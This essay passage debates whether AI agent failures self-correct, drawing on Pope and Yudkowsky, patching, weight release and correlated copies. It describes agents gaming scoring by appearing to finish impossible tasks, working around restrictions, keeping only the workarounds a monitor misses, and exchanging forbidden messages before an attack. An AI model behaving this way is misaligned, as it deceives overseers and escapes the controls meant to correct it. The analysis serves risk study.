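Pope is right that training isn't an adversary, but it does search for whatever behaviour scores well. If the scoring rewards a model for appearing to finish an impossible task, training will strengthen that habit. The developer therefore has to anticipate how the scoring could go wrong, which is much of what Yudkowsky is asking for. A training method that works 99% of the time also may not be enough when each model has so many users. If the industry released 50 models a year using such a method, about one every two years would have bad values. Testing would catch some of these, probably the obvious ones.

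The two sides disagree less than they seem to about agents already on sale. These agents face hostile users and web pages, and Pope accepts that this part of the problem is adversarial.

### Updates, copies and harm that nobody can undo

Agents are in some ways easier to monitor and update than ordinary software. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can see what the agents do and can replace the model for every customer at once, whereas Equifax was breached through a flaw for which a patch already existed. Anthropic reports that it strengthened its browser agent after a limited early release, and that the new version resisted an automated attacker combining many known techniques much better than the original did. A company loses this control when it publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), because it can't update or recall downloaded copies.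 Central updates can also spread a mistake everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

AI companies also rely heavily on their own agents, so they suffer some of the same failures as their customers. This should help correct those failures, but the difference from software is smaller than it sounds. Microsoft's staff used Windows too, and that didn't lead the company to find its old flaws.

Fixing a model also differs from fixing software. A programmer who corrects the length check in a booking program fixes that error for good. Retraining a model usually makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out, and may change other behaviour by accident. But a single round of training can reduce a tendency across thousands of situations that nobody listed, which no ordinary patch can do.

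Copies of a model share its weaknesses. A forged invoice might fool a few of a hotel chain's 500 receptionists, but if the chain uses 500 copies of one agent, an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. Widely used software has this problem too, but agents can also act on the error before anyone checks, by paying the invoice or passing it on to other agents.

People can reverse only some of an AI agent's mistakes. A hotel can restore a deleted database from a backup and cancel a mistaken order for towels. But it can't recall a guest list that its agent has emailed to a stranger, and it may never recover a payment to a criminal. A central update from the provider can't undo this kind of harm, however quickly it arrives.

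### From small failures to catastrophic ones

The self-correction argument holds only if fixing a small failure also prevents the large one, which requires them to share a cause. Sometimes they do, as when the fault that blew fuses on the Therac-20 gave patients fatal overdoses on its successor. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another forbidden messages weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, fixing the cause early, and not just the symptom, might have prevented the disaster.

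Small failures can also combine. Yudkowsky quotes an account of companies that emailed customers from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control, presumably thinking that any replies would vanish harmlessly. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have studied where replies might go and what they might contain. It could also have avoided the failure without knowing whether it was dangerous, which doesn't require the imagination to foresee the attack.

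Other catastrophes have no small version for anyone to learn from. An agent that trades shares might occasionally lose a little money because it misreads a price, and its maker can fix that. But a market crash might come from 10,000 copies of the agent that read the price correctly and all decide to sell in the same minute. No single customer's earlier losses would have revealed that danger, and reading prices more accurately would not prevent it.

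A repair can remove the warning without removing the danger. If a developer trains an agent against every workaround that a monitor catches, the agent may stop using workarounds, or it may keep using only the ones the monitor misses. The developer would see the same fall in alerts either way.

Suppose an agent's failures have two causes. Its trouble with dates leads to 1,000 small failures a year but could never do serious damage. Its habit of working around restrictions leads to 10 small failures a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If the vendor fixes the trouble with dates, small failures fall by 99%, from 1,010 to 10 a year, but the chance of a catastrophe stays the same.

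Customers are impressed and use the agent ten times as much. If both kinds of failure grow in proportion to use, there are 100 small failures a year, still about 90% fewer than at the start, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe has risen to about 1 in 100. If the vendor had instead fixed the agent's habit of working around restrictions, it would have removed that risk and reduced complaints by about 1%. A vendor that ranks repairs by the number of complaints would fix that habit last.
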